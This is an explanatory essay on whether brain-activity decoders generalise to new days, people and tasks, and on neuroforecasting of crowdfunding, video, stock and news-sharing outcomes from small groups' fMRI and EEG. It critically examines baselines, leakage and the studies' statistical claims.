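A test without leakage shows how well a decoder predicts new data of the kind it was trained on. In most studies of choice, that means more trials from the same person in the same hour. A claim about "human decisions" also covers other days, other people and other kinds of choice, and the decoder may fail on any of them.

### A ladder of tests

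Researchers can move away from the training data in steps, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

| New data | What changes in the signal | Test that shows success |
|---|---|---|
| More trials in the same session | Random noise, tiredness, slow drift | Hold out whole blocks of trials |
| Another day | Position of the head or cap, mood, practice at the task | Train on one day, test on another |
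| Another person | Shape of the brain and skull, location of each activity pattern, strategy | Hold out whole people |
| Another task | Options, pictures, movements, perhaps the reasons for choosing | Train on one task, test on another |
| Another laboratory or population | Scanner, instructions, age, health | External validation, which means testing the finished decoder unchanged |

The order is only approximate. A decoder might work for new players of one game but fail when a player it was trained on starts a different game.

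Researchers usually use leave-one-person-out testing to check whether a decoder works on new people. With 20 volunteers, they train a decoder on 19, test it on the twentieth, and repeat until each person has been left out once. The average can hide large differences. *Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026), a comparison of EEG decoders, reports a leave-one-person-out accuracy of 55.9% for its better model, but the individual tests ranged from 21% to 100%. Someone planning to use such a decoder on a new person cannot tell beforehand where in this range its accuracy will fall.

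Even a small change of situation can make a decoder fail, though it doesn't always. In the 2023 study of context and reasons, decoders of people's intentions failed when the context changed. But *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* trained a decoder under one reward rule to tell which task people were doing, then tested it under another rule. Its accuracy in two brain regions was about 54%, little different from when the rule stayed the same. The memory-task decoders that Schroeder and colleagues tested were less accurate across days than within one.

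### Why most decoders are built for one person

Suppose a decoder uses a single voxel. In Ann's brain the voxel is more active before left presses, and in Ben's it is more active before right presses. A decoder trained on one person's data could work well for that person. If researchers pool the two sets of data, the differences cancel and the voxel no longer predicts the press. Adding 1,000 people would not help if half were like Ann and half like Ben.

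Such mismatches are common because brains differ in their folds and in where fine patterns of activity lie. Researchers routinely stretch each fMRI scan to fit a standard brain, which lines up the large regions but not patterns a few millimetres across. In EEG, the voltage at each electrode depends partly on which way the active patch of cortex faces, so the same activity can produce different voltages in two people.

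*Mitigating Subject Dependency in EEG Decoding with Subject-Specific Low-Rank Adapters* (Klein, Minakowski and colleagues, 2026) states that large models trained on many people often do no better than simpler models fitted to individuals. But fitting a decoder to one person takes a lot of data from that person. *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered* (Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI to decode how quickly and confidently 50 people made each decision about what they saw, and concluded that robust decoding takes several hundred trials per person, far more than many studies of choice collect.

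How much accuracy a decoder loses on new people depends on what it decodes. Zhang, Shapovalenko and colleagues (2025), in *MultiDiffNet*, tested EEG decoders on new recordings from people in the training data and on people they had kept out of it entirely. These are the results for EEGNet, a small and widely used neural network:

| What the decoder identified | Chance level | People in the training data | New people |
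|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 26 flickering targets a person watched | 4% | 89% | 81% |
| Whether a stimulus was the one a person was waiting for | 50% or more | 89% | 87% |
| Which of four movements a person imagined | 25% | 67% | 46% |
| Which of 11 items a person spoke silently | 9% | 11% | 11% |

A flickering target drives a similar rhythm in everyone's visual cortex, so the decoder transfers well between people. Imagined movements have no outside trigger, and the decoder lost half of its advantage over chance on them, although that data came from only nine people. Free choices are probably more like imagined movements than like responses to flickering targets.

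### Aligning brains and adapting decoders

One remedy is to translate one person's brain activity into another's. Researchers show Ann and Ben the same pictures in the scanner and fit a formula that turns Ben's response to each picture into Ann's. They can then translate Ben's later recordings and run them through the decoder trained on Ann. Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024) explored this approach in *Through their eyes*, using fMRI scans of people looking at photographs, 982 of which everyone had seen. Free choices involve no shared picture, so researchers would have to align the brains on pictures or films and hope that the same formula also fits the signals that precede a choice.

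Another remedy keeps most of the decoder the same for everyone and adds a small correction for each person. Klein and colleagues write the weights of one layer of a neural network as

W(person) = W(shared) + A(person) × B(person),

where A and B are narrow tables of numbers. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 shared weights. If A has four columns and B has four rows, the correction needs only 800 numbers, so it takes less data to learn. For imagined movements, this beat both a single model for everybody and separate models for each person.

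Researchers can also train a decoder on other people's data first, then on the new person's. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) compares this with a simple decoder trained only on the new person's data. The decoders trained first on other people were clearly better until the researchers used more than 70% of the new person's training data.

These methods are useful, but they change what researchers can claim about a decision forecast. If a decoder needs 50 of a gambler's bets to adapt to her, the baseline predictor should have the same 50 bets, from which it could learn how often she bets and whether she bets more after a loss. A fair test would compare both on her later bets.

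### Decision decoders tested on new people

The risk-taking game in UT Austin's announcement was a balloon game. *Predicting risky choices from brain activity patterns* (Helfinstein, Schonberg and colleagues, 2014) analysed fMRI scans of 108 healthy adults who played it. Each pump of a balloon earned five points. Players could cash out at any time to keep the points from that balloon, but they lost them if it burst first.

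The researchers used scans from the successful pump just before each choice rather than from the choice itself, because pumping and cashing out involve different expectations of reward. They matched each pump that came before a cash-out with a pump at the same stage of another balloon, after which the player pumped again. The risk, the points at stake and the player's last action were therefore the same in both cases. This deals with the main objection to many studies of risky choice, that the decoder may only be detecting the options.

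Helfinstein and colleagues then made two average activity maps for each person, one for pumps before a cash-out and one for pumps before another pump. They trained a decoder on 90 people, tested it on the other 18, and rotated the groups until everyone had been in the test group. The decoder classified 71.8% of the maps correctly, and the best of 500 analyses with shuffled labels reached 67%.

A much simpler decoder did almost as well using only two numbers per map: the average activity in regions more active before risky choices, and the average in regions more active before safe ones. It was right 67% of the time for new people, compared with 57% and 59% for each number alone. This may explain why the original decoder transferred to new people, since averages over large regions do not require fine patterns to match between brains.

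The result is still far from a forecast of a player's next move. Each map was an average over about 7.5 pumps. If the noise were independent from pump to pump and followed a bell curve, 72% accuracy on such averages could mean as little as 58% on single pumps. Cash-outs were also rare. Each player made about 70 pumps and 11 cash-outs, so always predicting "pump" would be right 86% of the time. Even if the decoder were 72% accurate on both single pumps and single cash-outs, only about 29% of its cash-out forecasts would be correct.

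Players' reaction times, which can be measured without a scanner, also gave a clue to their choices. They averaged 689 milliseconds for the pump before a cash-out and 546 milliseconds for the matched pump. Helfinstein and colleagues allowed for this difference when they estimated brain activity, but they did not report how well reaction time alone would predict the choice. If we assume a bell curve, their test statistic implies that picking the slower of a person's two average times as the one before a cash-out would be right about 62% of the time. This is easier than classifying each map separately, so the figure is not directly comparable with 71.8%.

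*Investigating the Neural Bases of Risky Decision Making Using Multi-Voxel Pattern Analysis* also used leave-one-person-out testing and reports 70.3% accuracy for 133 people who chose between a certain $20 and a gamble. This figure, too, is based on two average maps per person. But the researchers did not match the gambles that people accepted with those they refused, so the objection about the options still applies.

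A more recent study tested only the lowest step of the ladder. Berg, Emich and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, scanned 135 people, 58 of whom had an anxiety-related disorder. They played a game in which they chose one of two roads for a farmer. The short road promised a better harvest but sometimes brought the player an electric shock, while the long road was safe. A shape on the screen showed whether the short road was dangerous. Before each choice, players had to imagine taking each road in turn.

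Berg and colleagues trained separate decoders for each person on five blocks of the game and tested them on the sixth. They report accuracy as d′ ("d-prime"), which is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Zero means guessing. The successful regions scored between about 0.77 and 0.98, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 65% to 69% if a decoder is equally good at both choices. Players took the short road on 81% of trials, so a decoder with those scores would be right less often than someone who always predicted the short road.

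It is also unclear how much of this came from imagining the two roads. The visual cortex gave the highest score, so the decoder may have detected the shape on the screen. Suppose a player makes 90 choices, 18 of them with the dangerous shape, and avoids the short road on 11 of those 18 and on six of the other 72. Predicting "avoid" whenever the dangerous shape appears would give a d′ of about 1.7, well above the score from any of the brain regions. Berg and colleagues note that players may often have decided before they began to imagine anything, and that the signals could reflect preparation to move.

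The best evidence that a decoder can work beyond a single study comes from shopping. *Whole-brain Prediction Analysis with GraphNet* (2011) describes a decoder trained on purchase data from Knutson and colleagues. The training penalises squared differences between the weights of neighbouring voxels. This favours weights that change smoothly across the brain, which may make the decoder less sensitive to small differences in anatomy. The decoder also predicted purchases by new people, scanned years later with different products. That comes close to external validation, although the shopping task was the same.

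The remaining steps appear to be untested for decisions. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a decoder trained on a person's risky choices still works on that person a month later. Nobody seems to have trained a decoder on the balloon game and tested it on the hallway game with treasure and bombs either, which could show whether it detects risk-taking in general. An independent laboratory could also test another group's finished decoder, unchanged, on its own volunteers.

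### A competition with 1,183 teams

A large competition in 2025 gives some idea of how hard it is to decode brain activity in new people. Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *EEG Foundation Challenge*, offered teams EEG from more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21. The organisers kept the test recordings to themselves, and nobody in them appeared in the training data. In one challenge, teams had to estimate how quickly people pressed a button after one of two flickering patterns became stronger. The score was

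normalised error = √(average squared error) / standard deviation of the true times.

Perfect estimates score 0, and always giving the average response time scores 1. The winning team scored 0.887, according to the 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Final Leaderboard*, so its estimates accounted for 1 − 0.887², or 21%, of the variation in response times. If the times had a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds, the typical error would be about 355 milliseconds, compared with 400 for always giving the average. More computing did not improve results much. A team from Meta combined about 15 models and came fourth with 0.911, according to NeuralBench's *Reproducing tasks from the EEG Foundation Challenge 2025*.

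The task was easier than forecasting because the EEG covered 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the stimulus, which nearly always included the press. The organisers also told teams when each trial began and left live decoding out of the competition.

Always giving the average is a weak baseline, too. If a quarter of the variation came from some people being slower than others, guessing each person's average time would score √0.75 = 0.866 without any EEG, better than the winner. A model tested on new people isn't given their averages, but it might estimate them from signs of age in the EEG. *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding* (Aimoldin, Mussabayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shortcuts by moving the start of the recording window. If the window starts 100 milliseconds later, the press comes 100 milliseconds earlier within it, and a model that has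 located the press should shift its estimate by that amount. The models' estimates shifted in the right direction but by too little, so the models were only partly locating the press.

The other challenge was to estimate a score for behaviour problems such as aggression, which was calculated from a questionnaire parents had filled in. The best result was 0.978, which means it explained about 4% of the variation, and only three teams scored below 0.99. Even these results may be inflated, because the organisers accidentally left recordings from the same person next to each other in the test data, and some teams exploited this.

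### Pretrained models

Many researchers hope that pretrained models will make decoders work on new people. Such a model first learns from thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, for example by filling in missing stretches of the signal. Researchers then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled recordings. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these models on 13 data sets, both on new people and with a little data from the person being tested. Smaller models trained from scratch for a single task were competitive on many tasks, and larger pretrained models were not reliably better than smaller pretrained ones.

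*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained ten models on up to 79,910 hours of EEG. The best reached an average balanced accuracy of 59.05% on 23 tasks, 3.6 points above the best earlier model, though some settings were chosen using test scores, which may have raised the figure slightly. A model with 46 million adjustable numbers outperformed models with hundreds of millions or two billion. The tasks included identifying sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements, but not predicting people's choices.

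### Why predicting brain responses is different

The most impressive results on new people come from models that do the reverse of decoding and predict brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts the fMRI response to a video, a sound or a text. The study used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. For one set of films, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response of a group it had not been trained on, about twice the correlation of a typical group member's own scan with that average.

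This does not show that decisions can be forecast, because the people in the scanner were mostly watching or listening, and the model outputs a pattern of brain activity, not a choice. More fundamentally, a response computed from the stimulus cannot contain information that the stimulus lacks. If TRIBE v2 received the picture of a hallway with two chests and one bomb, it would predict the same response every time, whether the player was about to enter the hallway or skip it. A decoder that used this predicted response could at best match a good baseline built on the options. A real recording can improve on that baseline by capturing what differs between two people, or between two occasions, when the options are the same.

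With up to an hour of a new person's scans, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's responses significantly better. But its predictions would still be the same for two identical hallways.

In *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave some models the new person's recent brain activity as well as the film. This greatly improved predictions of the next few fMRI images, and a simple linear model generally did better than neural networks. Recent recordings therefore contain information that the film does not. Part of the gain is probably because the blood signal changes slowly, which makes successive images similar. The study did not test whether the extra information helps predict choices.

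### Traits, and the people for whom models fail

External validation is more common for traits, such as intelligence or symptoms of anxiety, than for single decisions. In 2024 Matthew Rosenblatt and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that most earlier studies of this kind had used too few people to detect a weak effect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% level, researchers need to test about 85 new people, and for a correlation of 0.1 they need about 780. So a failed external test with 50 people may be weak evidence against the model. Rosenblatt's team also found that a model's correlation in its own data set was often within 0.2 of its correlation in another. This is fairly encouraging, although 0.2 is a wide margin for a model whose correlation in its own data set is 0.3.

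Without an external test, high accuracy can be hard to interpret. In the study of 133 people choosing between $20 and a gamble, the researchers also report that a decoder distinguished people with high and low risk tolerance with 94.4% accuracy. But they compared only the 36 most and the 36 least risk-tolerant people and left out the 61 in between. If the decoder were 60% accurate for those 61, its accuracy for everyone would be about 79%. The researchers also estimated risk tolerance from choices made during the scan, so the two groups had accepted different gambles, and their average brain maps may differ for that reason.

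In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Abigail Greene and colleagues trained models to predict scores on tests of memory and other abilities from brain activity. The models had learned a typical profile, in which a high or low score goes together with certain social and clinical characteristics. They tended to fail for people who did not fit the profile, such as a high scorer whose other characteristics were typical of low scorers. The same pattern appeared in three data sets.

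A decoder of risky choices could have the same problem. Suppose the gamblers in its training data are mostly young men and the cautious players mostly older women. The decoder may learn signs of age and sex, and would then be repeatedly wrong about a cautious young man. An accuracy of 80% could mean that it is right 80% of the time for everyone, or that it is always right for 80% of people and always wrong for the rest. Leave-one-person-out testing can show which is true if researchers report the result for each person. Berg and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. In two regions, their decoders were less accurate for people who found uncertainty harder to tolerate.

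### Whether more data would close the gap

Optimists can point out that data sets of brain recordings are still small. Each doubling of the hours of training data per person raised the accuracy of TRIBE v2 by the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The LaBraM models also improved with more data, and a broad mix of sources seemed to help more than extra hours from similar ones. Several methods already adapt to a new person with much less data than training from scratch would need. If the signals that precede choices have a common form in different people, larger samples could reveal it and leave only a small correction for each person.

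This may not be enough. In the LaBraM experiments, the smallest model stopped benefiting from more data at around 22,000 hours, and the next size up at around 40,000. Klein and colleagues cite research in which decoding improved much more with extra data from each person than with extra people. In *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking*, Tao (2026) tried to identify from EEG which of five vowels new listeners were hearing. Average accuracy stayed between 20.6% and 20.9%, where guessing gives 20%, whether the decoder learned from three people or 15. Pretrained models learn from far more people than that, so this result is only weak evidence against the optimists.

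More data also cannot help predict a choice that depends on noise that has not yet occurred, as in Schurger's model of spontaneous movements. A model trained on hours of recordings of people sleeping or watching films may learn a lot about EEG and fMRI signals but little about how people choose. To find out whether one decoder can predict a person's choices in both a balloon game and a shop, researchers would need to record the same people making several kinds of decision on different days, with enough choices of each kind to compare the decoder with a good baseline.

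## Forecasting markets from a small group's brain activity

Neuroforecasting uses a group's average brain activity to forecast a total, such as a product's sales, so the differences between people that make many decoders fail matter less. Researchers record brain activity while a few dozen people view the same items, perhaps film trailers or appeals for loans. For each item, they average the activity of a chosen brain region across the group. They then test whether the items with the highest averages also did best in a much larger population.

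### How personal quirks cancel

In this invented example, five people in a scanner see four videos, and each later chooses two of them to watch in full. The numbers show the strength of a brain signal, and a tick marks a video the person chose:

| | Video A | Video B | Video C | Video D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 6 ✓ | 3 | 5 ✓ | 7 |
| Viewer 2 | 1 ✓ | 8 ✓ | 5 | 6 |
| Viewer 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 ✓ | 7 ✓ |
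| Viewer 4 | 0 ✓ | 3 | 8 ✓ | 9 |
| Viewer 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 ✓ | 6 ✓ |
| Average signal | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Viewers who chose it | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the public that chose it | 20% | 40% | 65% | 75% |

If we predicted that each viewer would choose the two videos that gave them the strongest signals, we would be right about 12 of the 20 decisions, or 60%, compared with 50% by guessing. Yet the average signal ranks the videos exactly as the public does. Viewer 1 responded unusually strongly to video A and viewer 2 to video B, but these quirks mostly cancel in the average. The viewers' choices, however, rank the videos wrongly, because five people are too few for the quirks in their choices to cancel.

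A formula shows how fast this works. Let s be the share of the variation in one person's responses that everyone has in common, and suppose the rest is personal and independent. The average of n people then has a correlation with the common part of

r = √[s / (s + (1 − s)/n)].

If s is 10%, one person's responses correlate with the common part at 0.32, and the average of 30 people's responses correlates with it at 0.88.

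The same formula applies to choices, so cancelling alone does not justify using a scanner. Cancelling also removes only quirks that differ from person to person. If all the participants are students at the same university, the tastes they share will stay in the average no matter how many students the researchers scan.

### Why brain activity might beat choices

*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) argues that some of the brain activity behind a choice is more widely shared than the choice itself. It describes a choice as developing in stages. A person first has a quick emotional response, which fMRI can detect in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to expected rewards. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines this response with considerations such as risk and time, and the result motivates the person to act. Two people might feel equally drawn to a film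 about whales, but one might decline to support it because they are short of money.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, put this into an equation. The value of an option to a person is

value = shared part (the same for everyone) + personal part (different for each person).

On this account, accumbens activity mostly reflects the shared part, while choices reflect both the shared and personal parts. The personal part adds noise to forecasts when the group is small and bias when it is unrepresentative. Forecasts based on accumbens activity should therefore still work in populations unlike the group scanned, while forecasts based on choices should get worse.

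### Funding for documentary films

The 2017 study used Kickstarter, a website where members of the public fund projects. Thirty people in an fMRI scanner were shown 36 proposals for documentary films. For each one, they saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then had four seconds to decide whether to support the film. One randomly chosen decision was carried out with money from a $5 allowance. Half of the projects eventually reached their funding goals, but they were still collecting money during the scans, so nobody knew which would succeed.

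Brain activity predicted the scanned participants' own choices poorly. A model using selected brain regions classified those choices with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for a model using the ratings participants gave the projects after the scan. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so adding brain data to the ratings did not improve accuracy.

For funding on Kickstarter, the order was reversed, and the brain regions predicted more accurately (59.1%) than the group's average ratings and choices (52.9%). Of these regions, only the accumbens was significantly related to funding (p = 0.029). A model using the whole brain correctly predicted funding for 67% of projects. In a second study, with 32 new people and 36 new projects, the brain regions gave 61.1% accuracy and behaviour gave 55.8%.

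Brain activity predicted the market more accurately than behaviour did in both studies, but the gap of five or six percentage points is only about two projects out of 36. Averaging also helped less than it could in theory, since the brain regions predicted the market about as accurately as they predicted individuals' choices. In the second study, only 14 of the 36 projects succeeded, so always predicting failure would also have been 61.1% accurate.

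Genevsky and colleagues report p = 0.008 for the 59.1% accuracy, but someone guessing would get at least 21 of 36 projects right about one time in five. That p-value would fit a test on about 200 independent cases. The researchers describe splitting the data by trial, and a fifth of the study's 1,080 viewings is 216, so the test may have counted viewings of the same project as separate cases.

The baseline was also weak. Ten of the 12 projects with a picture of a face reached their goal, compared with six of the 12 that showed text and two of the 12 that showed a place. Predicting success for faces and failure for places would have been right for 20 of those 24 projects. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures a model's fit with a penalty for extra predictors, and lower values are better. These counts imply an AIC of about 44 for a model that uses only the type of picture, compared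 with published values of 52 for the brain regions and 55 for behaviour.

The researchers report that their results did not change when they controlled for picture type, so the accumbens signal probably reflected more than a liking for faces. But they do not report how accurate forecasts based on picture type alone were, so it is unclear how much the scans add.

### Populations unlike the people in the scanner

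The 2025 study tested the prediction about unrepresentative groups. Genevsky and colleagues reused scans of 32 people who had seen the 36 film projects from the second crowdfunding study, and of 33 people who had watched 32 YouTube videos. They then recruited 2,956 people online to choose between pairs of the film projects, and a separate group of 992 to watch the first 15 seconds of each video and say whether they wanted to keep watching.

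Activity in the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex accounted for 25% of the variation in how popular the film projects were online and 22% of the variation in how popular the videos were. Only the accumbens contributed significantly. The choices of the people in the scanner accounted for 10% of the variation for the film projects and 0.5% for the videos.

The researchers next divided each online group into quarters according to how closely people resembled the scanned group in age, sex, education and other characteristics. The table shows how many standard deviations an item's popularity rose when the predictor rose by one standard deviation:

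| Items and predictor | Most similar quarter | Least similar quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Films, choices in the scanner | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Films, accumbens activity | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Videos, choices in the scanner | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Videos, accumbens activity | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Two findings fit the theory. Across both experiments, forecasts from choices became significantly weaker as the online groups became less similar (p = 0.012), while forecasts from the accumbens did not (p = 0.558). Responses were also more alike from person to person in the accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex (agreement of 0.44 versus 0.27 for films, and 0.41 versus 0.20 for videos).

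The video results are weaker support than they seem, because choices did not forecast popularity even in the most similar quarter. For films, brain activity had almost no advantage over choices in that quarter. Choices accounted for 19% of the variation and the two brain regions for 21%, but choices had a slightly better AIC. Together they accounted for 36%. A company that can scan people who resemble its customers could therefore learn about as much from their choices as from the scans, although adding the scans might still improve the forecast.

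These "markets" were also surveys, with no money at stake. The online groups' preferences correlated at only 0.12 with real outcomes on Kickstarter and 0.24 with those on YouTube, and neither correlation was significant. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that differences in people, design and timing may explain this. So the study shows that accumbens activity is related to what many other people say they prefer, but not that it can forecast a real market.

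### Share prices

Share prices are a harder test, because investors try to exploit anything that predicts them. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (Stallen, Borg and Knutson, 2021), 34 people saw price charts of 14 unnamed American stocks. Each chart advanced one day at a time for ten days, and each day people chose whether to bet $1 on a rise. Accumbens activity forecast the next day's price (p = 0.028), but people's choices did not. Activity in the insula, a region associated with expected losses and uncertainty, was higher before prices changed direction.

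Before running a second experiment with 39 new people and 14 new stocks, the researchers registered their plan. The accumbens result did not replicate (p = 0.96), but the insula result did (p = 0.021). They also trained a model on each experiment and tested it on the other. A simple version, which used insula activity, the previous price movement and the interaction between them, was right 58% of the time when trained on one experiment and 66% when trained on the other.

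This is a better test than most because it used new people, new stocks and a registered plan. But prices in the first experiment tended to reverse from one day to the next. The size of that tendency implies that predicting the opposite of the last movement would have been right about 62% of the time, close to the 66%. Stallen and colleagues don't report how accurate predictions from the last movement alone would have been. All 14 stocks also covered the same ten days, and share prices tend to rise and fall together, so the 140 price changes in each experiment were not independent tests.

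Van Brussel, Boksem and colleagues (2023), in *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance*, gave professionals a more realistic task. They scanned 34 investors, who averaged 19 years in finance, while the investors studied 44 anonymous companies from 2000 to 2011. Five screens showed each company's profile, share price history, accounts, valuation and news. The investors then predicted whether each company's shares would do better or worse than their sector over the next year. Half of the companies' shares did better than their sector.

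The investors were right 52.6% of the time on average. In cross-validation, a model using their predictions got 19 of the 44 companies right (43%), as did a model using the financial figures. A model using accumbens activity got 30 right, or 68%, with a 95% range of 52% to 81%.

The two stock studies found predictive activity in different brain regions. The accumbens result did not replicate with students but held with investors, while insula activity in the investor study forecast neither stocks' success nor their changes of direction. The tasks differed greatly, and a forecast for tomorrow might well depend on different signals than a forecast for next year. But this explanation came after the results, and anyone using the method would need to know beforehand which region to trust.

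### News, advertisements and visual responses

*Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures* (Chan, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) reports the strongest test of a finished model. The researchers trained two models on scans from an earlier study of 80 articles and registered the models before using them. They then scanned 94 new people, 44 at an American university and 50 at a Dutch one, as they read summaries of 96 *New York Times* articles. The outcome was the number of times Facebook users had shared each article, which ranged from 44 to about 25,000.

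One model used average activity in nine large sets of regions, including those linked to value and to thinking about oneself and other people. Its scores were related to sharing in the new data, just as averages over large regions worked on new people in the balloon game. The other model used 5,137 separate voxels. Its coefficient was 0.80 on its training data but 0.01 on the new data.

The study also supports the idea that brain responses are more widely shared than opinions. American participants' ratings of how much they wanted to read each article forecast sharing significantly better than Dutch participants' ratings did, while the brain model worked about equally well for both groups. But among the Americans, ratings had a larger coefficient than brain activity when both were in the same model (0.37 against 0.22), so asking Americans was at least as informative as scanning them.

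Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, pooled 16 fMRI data sets covering 572 people and 739 messages, including health campaigns, advertisements and crowdfunding appeals. Activity related to reward and to social thinking was associated with a message's success, both among the people scanned and in large populations. Brain activity also provided information about success in large populations that the scanned people's own reports did not.

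Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, reports that activity in regions used for thinking about other people's minds improved on predictions from people's own answers. This does not fit well with the theory that the quick reward response is the most widely shared part of a choice. The effect in large populations was d = 0.22 (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations), which is equivalent to explaining about 1% of the variation in success. Averaging over a group could predict success better if this figure describes single viewings, but the effect also varied between kinds of message, and the researchers told Dolan that explaining why is an important task.

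Alternatively, the shared part might arise even earlier, when people see an item. *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes* (2023) used EEG, which mainly records the cortex and cannot isolate the accumbens. Electrical responses throughout the period after a picture appeared contained information about individual choices, and a somewhat smaller set contained information about success in the market. The responses predicted market success even when the group's own choices did not match the market's. The accumbens might respond to a shared visual reaction, or both might depend on the same features of a picture, such as the faces on Kickstarter.

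### Few items and many choices of analysis

Because each item counts as one case, a correlation across 36 items must exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Across six items, it must exceed 0.81. Kühn and colleagues based a 2016 forecast of chocolate sales on six advertisements.

Selective publication can also exaggerate the results of such small studies. If the true correlation is 0.2 and many teams test 36 items each, only about one team in five would find a significant correlation, and those significant correlations would average about 0.4. Pooling data sets does not solve this when they come from the laboratories that published the successes. According to Dolan, the 2025 analysis used 16 experiments that its co-authors had all run.

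Researchers can also choose which regions and moments to analyse. Genevsky and colleagues made two such choices in their 2017 study, and both are forms of leakage. They looked for moments when activity differed significantly between funded and unfunded projects, then used those moments in their model. For the whole-brain model, they kept 1% of the voxels because this threshold had given the highest accuracy.

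Van Brussel and colleagues made a similar choice. They summarised accumbens activity on the five screens with two scores, then cross-validated only the one that was related to performance across all 44 companies. Their 68% is therefore probably too high.

Researchers have some good answers to this criticism. They usually pick the accumbens in advance, based on earlier studies, and the studies of films, videos, stocks and investors used the same coordinates for it. The 2025 film and video analysis used a fixed window, the first four seconds of each item. Scholz and colleagues processed all 16 data sets in the same way, which removes much of the freedom to choose a favourable analysis.

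No study has yet registered its forecasts before the outcomes were known. Genevsky and colleagues scanned their volunteers before the Kickstarter outcomes were known, but fitted their model afterwards. Chan and colleagues fixed their model in advance, but the articles were at least a year old and readers had already shared them. Stallen and colleagues scanned people in 2016 using prices from 2015. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to scan people just before prices change, as a trader would have to do. To make a convincing forecast, researchers would need to publish predictions for perhaps 100 new items before anyone could know the outcomes.

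### Thirty scans or a large survey

When the 2025 study appeared, Rotterdam School of Management (2025) announced that marketers could predict successful products "by scanning the brains of just a few dozen people". Genevsky and colleagues had tested how many people were needed by repeatedly drawing smaller groups from their data. The accumbens result typically became significant with 14 people for films and 23 for videos, and they concluded that 20 to 25 were enough. But this analysis varied only the number of people, so it cannot show how well the forecast would work for other films or videos.

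Marketers also need to compare scans with alternatives they could buy for the same money, such as surveys. Suppose a scan costs $600 and an answer to an online survey costs $3. Thirty scans would then cost as much as 6,000 answers. If 10% of the variation in one person's brain responses is shared, as in the earlier calculation, the average of 30 scans has a correlation of 0.88 with the shared part. If 5% of the variation in survey answers is shared, the average of 64 people's answers would correlate as strongly with the shared part of those answers. Even if only 1% is shared, 330 people would be enough, at a cost of $990.

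This calculation assumes that the people surveyed resemble the market. If they don't, surveying more of them will not remove the bias, and scans would have an advantage if accumbens responses are the same in different populations. That could be useful when customers are hard to reach or unwilling to take part. Even a large survey can fail: for the film projects, the choices of 2,956 people online were almost unrelated to the projects' outcomes on Kickstarter. But those people were recruited for a different purpose, years after the projects had closed, and a survey of Kickstarter's own users during the campaign might have done much better. The 2017 study compared the scans only with the ratings and choices of the same 30 people.

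A third competitor is a model that forecasts from the item itself, without scans or surveys. Averaging people's responses removes what is peculiar to each person and leaves the item's general effect, which a good enough model could in principle estimate from the item. Such a model might start with whether a picture shows a face. TRIBE v2 already predicts a group's average brain response to new films from the films themselves, although nobody seems to have tested whether those predictions can forecast sales. Such predictions cannot explain why two viewers choose differently, but forecasting a market does not require explaining individual differences.

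## Statistical prediction and foresight about one person

A jury has to judge one defendant, so it can't ignore the differences between individuals as a market forecaster can. In 1978 a Texas court convicted Thomas Barefoot of killing a police officer. At his sentencing, two psychiatrists testified that there was a "one hundred percent and absolute chance" that he would commit more violence, and the jury sentenced him to death, according to The Marshall Project's *A Dangerous Brain* (2018).

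The psychiatrists claimed individual foresight, which means knowing in advance, with high and justified confidence, what a particular person will do on a particular occasion. Brain research has mostly offered statistical predictions, which are right more often than a baseline across many cases. An accuracy figure alone does not show how far such a prediction falls short of foresight.

### Two ways to be right 60% of the time

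Suppose a woman presses left and right equally often, and a decoder predicts 60% of her presses correctly. Every press may be 60% predictable from her brain activity, or one press in five may be fully predictable and the rest predictable only at chance, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% is also 60%.

If the decoder outputs only "left" or "right", its record of hits and misses looks the same in both cases. The difference appears when it also gives a probability for each press. This table assumes that the probabilities are correct:

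| | Every press 60% predictable | One press in five certain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 60% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Information per press | 0.03 bits | 0.20 bits |

With 200 held-out presses, researchers could look at the 40 on which the decoder was most confident. It should get about 24 right in the first case and all 40 in the second. They need to compare its predictions with the actual presses, because a poorly calibrated decoder can assign 99% probability to predictions that are right only 60% of the time.

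Real decoders often fall between these extremes. In the matching-pennies simulation by Maoz and colleagues, accuracy rose from 83% to 92% when the system skipped the 30% of rounds with the lowest confidence. This implies that its predictions were correct in only about 62% of the skipped rounds.

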